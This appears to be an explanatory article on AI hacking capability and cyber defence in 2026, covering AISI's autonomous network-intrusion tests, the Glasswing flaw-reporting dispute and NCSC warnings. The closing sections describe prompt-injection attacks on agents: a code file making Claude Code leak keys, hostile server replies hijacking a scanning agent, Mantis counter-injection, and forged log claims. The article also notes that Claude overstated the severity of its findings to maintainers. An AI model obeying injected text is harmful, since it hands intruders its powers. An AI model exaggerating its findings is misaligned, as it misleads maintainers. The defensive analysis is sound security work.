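| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in Constantin's title refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

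The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably at least 78%. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of 12 successes in 12 independent runs would be *p*^12, which is below 5% when *p* is under 0.78. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they don't show what share of other networks the model could break into.

AISI had previously seen models apply known techniques. The two Astra models also formed and tested hypotheses about the network, and built or repaired their own tools.

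Progress since the spring has been fast. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much.

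### What the test left out

AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI normally uses to stop its models from helping with hacking. A member of the public who asked GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a company would face refusals and monitoring, though these don't always work. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around them, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra therefore failed to refuse about one request in twelve, although someone who keeps trying also gives OpenAI more chances to notice.

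Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the other limits that AISI acknowledged. The network had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search through.

A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but AISI considers that they effectively began with a foothold inside the network. The test is therefore better evidence that a model can take over a network from the inside than that it can break in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

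The result still matters because intruders often get a foothold through a stolen password or a deceived employee, and the models did the rest without help. AISI considers its results a lower bound on what the models can do. The results also support OpenAI's own rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

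### The missing defenders

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, suggests that the lack of a security team matters. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% on individual exercises in attacking networks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. The two models were almost level on evading detection, at 52% and 51%.

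Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The same model solved Zero Energy, which followed many standard defensive practices. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Irregular used different targets and AISI's models started with that accidental foothold.

Tests with human attackers give some idea of what a security team can do. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes exercises by the US government's cybersecurity agency. In one organisation, the security team took no more than 20 minutes to isolate each of the three computers the testers first broke into, forcing the testers to abandon that route. When the testers started again as if they had already broken in, weak settings for user accounts and cloud services still let them reach the most privileged systems.

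A team that reacts in 20 minutes would have many chances to interrupt a 15-hour attack, but it would have to notice the attack first. The second half of that exercise also shows that quick reactions don't make up for badly configured accounts.

An automated defender might react faster still. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that when the company's defending program closed connections and changed network rules during an attack, the success rate of AI attackers fell to between 0% and 55%. This is the company's account of its own product. The wide range shows that the defence's success depends heavily on the network around it.

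### Finding and repairing flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA reported that in the final in August 2025, the seven teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in copies of widely used open-source software, and repaired 43 of them. The systems also found 18 real flaws.

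Within months, researchers were finding real flaws in some of the most carefully tested software. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla's rating matters because AI systems tend to exaggerate how serious their findings are, as later reports to other projects showed.

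Repairing code, like attacking it, suits automation because a program can check the results on a copy of the software that nobody is using. After a repair, it can check that the exploit no longer works and that the software still passes its other tests.

### More flaws, more patches

The public catalogue of software flaws has grown very fast. Each flaw in it gets a number called a CVE, and 93,450 CVEs had appeared in 2026 by 9 November, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 109,000, compared with roughly 48,000 in 2025.

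The research group Epoch AI studied the increase using only flaws reported by 21 notable organisations, such as Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, to keep out low-quality reports. It thinks easier discovery is almost certainly part of the explanation but says there may be other causes.

Attackers exploit only some of the flaws on record, but if that share stays the same as the total grows, they exploit more flaws. At a hypothetical share of 1% in both years, attackers would have used about 480 different flaws in 2025 and about 1,090 in 2026. The number of attacks wouldn't necessarily have doubled, since criminals may use one flaw once and another thousands of times. Attackers have also had little time to exploit the newest flaws, so any share measured now could still rise.

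In September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had also been issuing patches at record rates since June, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

A patch protects a firm only after the firm installs it. Its publication can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Let *I* be the number of days a firm takes to install a patch, and *E* the number of days attackers need to turn the published change into a working attack. The firm is then exposed for

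max(0, *I* − *E*)

days. Suppose a firm takes 30 days. If attackers need 20, the firm is exposed for 10 days, and if AI cuts their time to one day, it is exposed for 29. A firm that installed the patch on the first day would be safe in both cases. Many are far slower than that. Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to research by Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.

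### The dispute over Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to its Mythos models so they could look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software for flaws, which it reports to each project's maintainers. It publishes running totals on a dashboard and lists individual findings in a ledger.

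VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity examined the ledger in November and called its record damning. Of 37,966 findings, Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. In the two months since September, it had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. Garrity had also traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them.

The dashboard's figures are more favourable. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

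| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The two accounts use different measures. Cornelißen (2026) compared them in *Glasswing* and found that Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Only 217 of these carry the label "fixed" in the ledger. VulnCheck also compares the 217 with all 37,966 findings. Most of these are findings that no outside expert has reviewed and Anthropic has not reported to anyone, so maintainers can't be expected to have fixed them.

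The share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched therefore doubled between May and November, which doesn't fit the claim that repairs have stalled. But the number waiting for a repair tripled, and that supports Garrity's main complaint, that AI finds flaws much faster than people can deal with them.

Anthropic's patch count may also overstate the company's contribution. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, a flaw counts as patched if a fix came after the report, which doesn't show that the report led to the fix.

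Anthropic acknowledges that checking is the bottleneck. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by October the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software and reviewed about 6,000 by hand. It had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive all findings. It also launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves.

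This moves work to people who often have little time for it. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer program included in a great many products. By early November, he had assessed 34 reports from Anthropic. Nineteen described no security flaw, six described minor ones, and nine were still undecided. Even if all nine are real, fewer than half of the 34 reports will have been correct. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%.

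Anthropic reports that 94.2% of findings are real, but that figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms have reviewed. It also counts as real duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. Many of the reports now going to maintainers are unreviewed, and the figure is weak evidence of how many of those are real.

Verifying every finding before reporting it can produce a much better ratio. Cornelißen's own, far smaller project does this, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 open-source projects. He has an interest in presenting that project well, just as VulnCheck has an interest in being a critical source of flaw data.

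Cornelißen also makes the most important objection to judging Glasswing by the ledger, which is that the ledger covers only open-source software. It leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and repair without telling anyone. These private repairs could be most of what the project has achieved, but outsiders can't confirm that because the companies don't publish the numbers.

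The number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,650 in November. Some earlier entries had been patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck suggests this may be because other researchers had found the same flaws. If several defenders independently find a flaw with AI, an attacker can probably find it too. Thousands of known but unrepaired flaws are therefore a risk even if nobody leaks the list.

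### AI-assisted attacks since September

In November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. It had reported no such rise two months earlier. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving software that lets AI agents carry out an attack. Developers originally wrote these programs for security teams to test their own networks. Attackers reportedly used one of them, Artex, to break into European Commission systems in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

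The NCSC emphasised that none of the weaknesses were new and that the programs gave attackers no new abilities. Compared with human attackers, the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures at once and cost little to run. Agents can now find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection in minutes, where it might once have gone unnoticed for years. Standard good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

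The NCSC gave no figures, so the "marked" increase could be anything from modest to very large. It also noted that the current programs are noisy, or easy to detect. Noisy attacks are more likely to be reported, so the agency could be unaware of quieter AI-assisted attacks.

The attacks in these field reports look much less advanced than the work in Zero Energy, where the models did original research. One reason may be that the attackers mostly relied on cheap open models or on illegal resellers of commercial ones. Another is that attackers can still exploit old weaknesses, so they often don't need new techniques. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, in most cases by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords.

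NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers AI highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. On the day AISI published its Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations that the models had changed the risks they face. The agency advised them to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

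### Which side gains more

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders, at least for now. As Martin reports, Chismon's argument starts from the point that an attack either works or it doesn't, and an automated system can use that clear signal to improve. Defenders have no such signal, because if nobody breaks in after a change to the network, the change may have stopped an attacker or there may have been no attacker.

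Mistakes also harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker usually loses only time when an attack fails, so an agent can try a thousand things. Defenders work on systems that people are using, where a faulty patch can cut off remote staff and a badly chosen network rule can stop a firm from taking orders. Chismon notes that a board may see little difference between an attack that shuts down the company's computers and a defensive blunder that does the same. A person therefore has to approve each risky action, which slows the defence.

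Some defenders complain that AI companies make this worse. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), of Cisco's security research group, argues that leading models have become so restrictive that they hamper security teams during an incident, while attackers face no such limits. OpenAI addresses this by offering approved security users a version with fewer refusals. A small manufacturer is unlikely to be approved, though a company it hires for security might be.

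Defenders may have an advantage because they own the code. They can search it for flaws before release, when no attacker has seen it, and they can use design documents and test results that outsiders lack. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* makes a similar point about agents that know a company's own software. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic expects AI to scan a significant share of the world's code in the near future, and adds that attackers can use the same ability to search for weaknesses. But attackers can't exploit flaws that developers remove before release.

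Defenders can also remove a whole class of flaw at once. A developer who replaces every carelessly built database query with a parameterised one prevents SQL injection throughout the program, including in places nobody had examined. Attackers have no equivalent, because finding one flaw doesn't give them the next.

Chismon's argument is stronger for defending live networks than for repairing code. Developers who work on a copy of the code have the clear signal that he attributes to attackers, and their failures also do little harm. The results from the AI Cyber Challenge and Firefox show how well AI can do under those conditions. Installing the repair is harder, because thousands of firms have to do it on systems that must keep running, and much old equipment will never receive a repair.

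The balance may therefore differ between organisations. A large software company can scan its own code with the best models and update its products centrally. The clerk's firm depends on other people's software, may have nobody to install updates promptly, and is now a more attractive target because an agent can attack it cheaply. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, told Computer Weekly that the most worrying development for now is new groups' growing access to powerful hacking tools.

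Chismon recommends starting defensive agents on low-risk tasks. The NCSC has published a way to judge the risk of automating an action, based on factors such as how many systems it affects and whether it can be reversed. The agency is also developing Cyber Shield, in which "red" agents would look for weaknesses in important networks and "blue" agents would defend them in real time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

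### Prompt injection against defensive agents

A defensive agent is exposed to prompt injection because it has to read what attackers write. Server logs record the text that visitors send, including text from visitors who are trying to break in. The agent may also have to examine suspicious e-mails, malicious programs, or changes that strangers propose to open-source code.

The attack on Claude Code, in which text in a code file made the agent send out secret keys, shows that agents that read code are at real risk. In *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking the AI Hackers via Prompt Injection* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tested an agent built to search for security flaws. They set up hostile web servers whose replies took control of the agent, which could have given an attacker access to the computer it ran on. They then added several layers of protection. The agent used CAI, the open-source software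 that Alias Robotics also credits for much of its progress on automated defence.

Defenders can also use prompt injection against AI attackers. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that hides text in a server's replies when it detects an attack by an AI agent. The text can send the agent on pointless tasks or give the defender access to the attacker's machine. Mantis worked more than 95% of the time in the paper's tests, against models that are now two years old.

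A hijacked agent can do more harm to a defender than to an attacker. An attacker can usually restart the agent. A defender's agent may have the power to disconnect computers, delete files or change who can log in, and an intruder who hijacks it gains those powers. Plans like Cyber Shield would give agents such powers on live networks, but neither experiment tested an agent under those conditions.

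False content may be harder to deal with than commands. Suppose an intruder writes in a log that the activity is part of an authorised security test. Firms do run such tests, and the logs from a real one could look identical. The e-mailed claim that the finance manager had approved a new account poses the same problem. The agent can find out whether such a claim is true only by checking with a source the intruder can't alter, such as a list of authorised tests kept on a separate system or the person who arranges them.

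A firm can also give the agent that reads logs no power to act, and have a reference monitor check any change a second agent proposes. Summarising threat reports for human analysts, one of Chismon's examples of a low-risk use, already works roughly this way. A hijacked summariser can't shut down the network, but it could leave an attack out of its summary, so analysts still need some alarms that don't pass through a model.

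### What a patch can and can't remove

Once Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, an attack on that flaw fails against every updated copy. Developers can't patch prompt injection this way, because the weakness lies in how a model learns to treat text rather than in a faulty line of code. Training makes attacks succeed less often, but an attacker can keep looking for wording that works.

However, the software around a model is ordinary code, and many of the failures in the recorded attacks occurred there. EchoLeak depended on a filter that missed one way of writing a link, and Claude for Chrome failed to check whether a click came from a person. An AI scanner could find mistakes like these so that they could be patched. It could also search for gaps in the monitor that restricts the clerk's assistant to approved suppliers. It would not help against a forged page that gives the wrong account number,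 because the page contains no software flaw.
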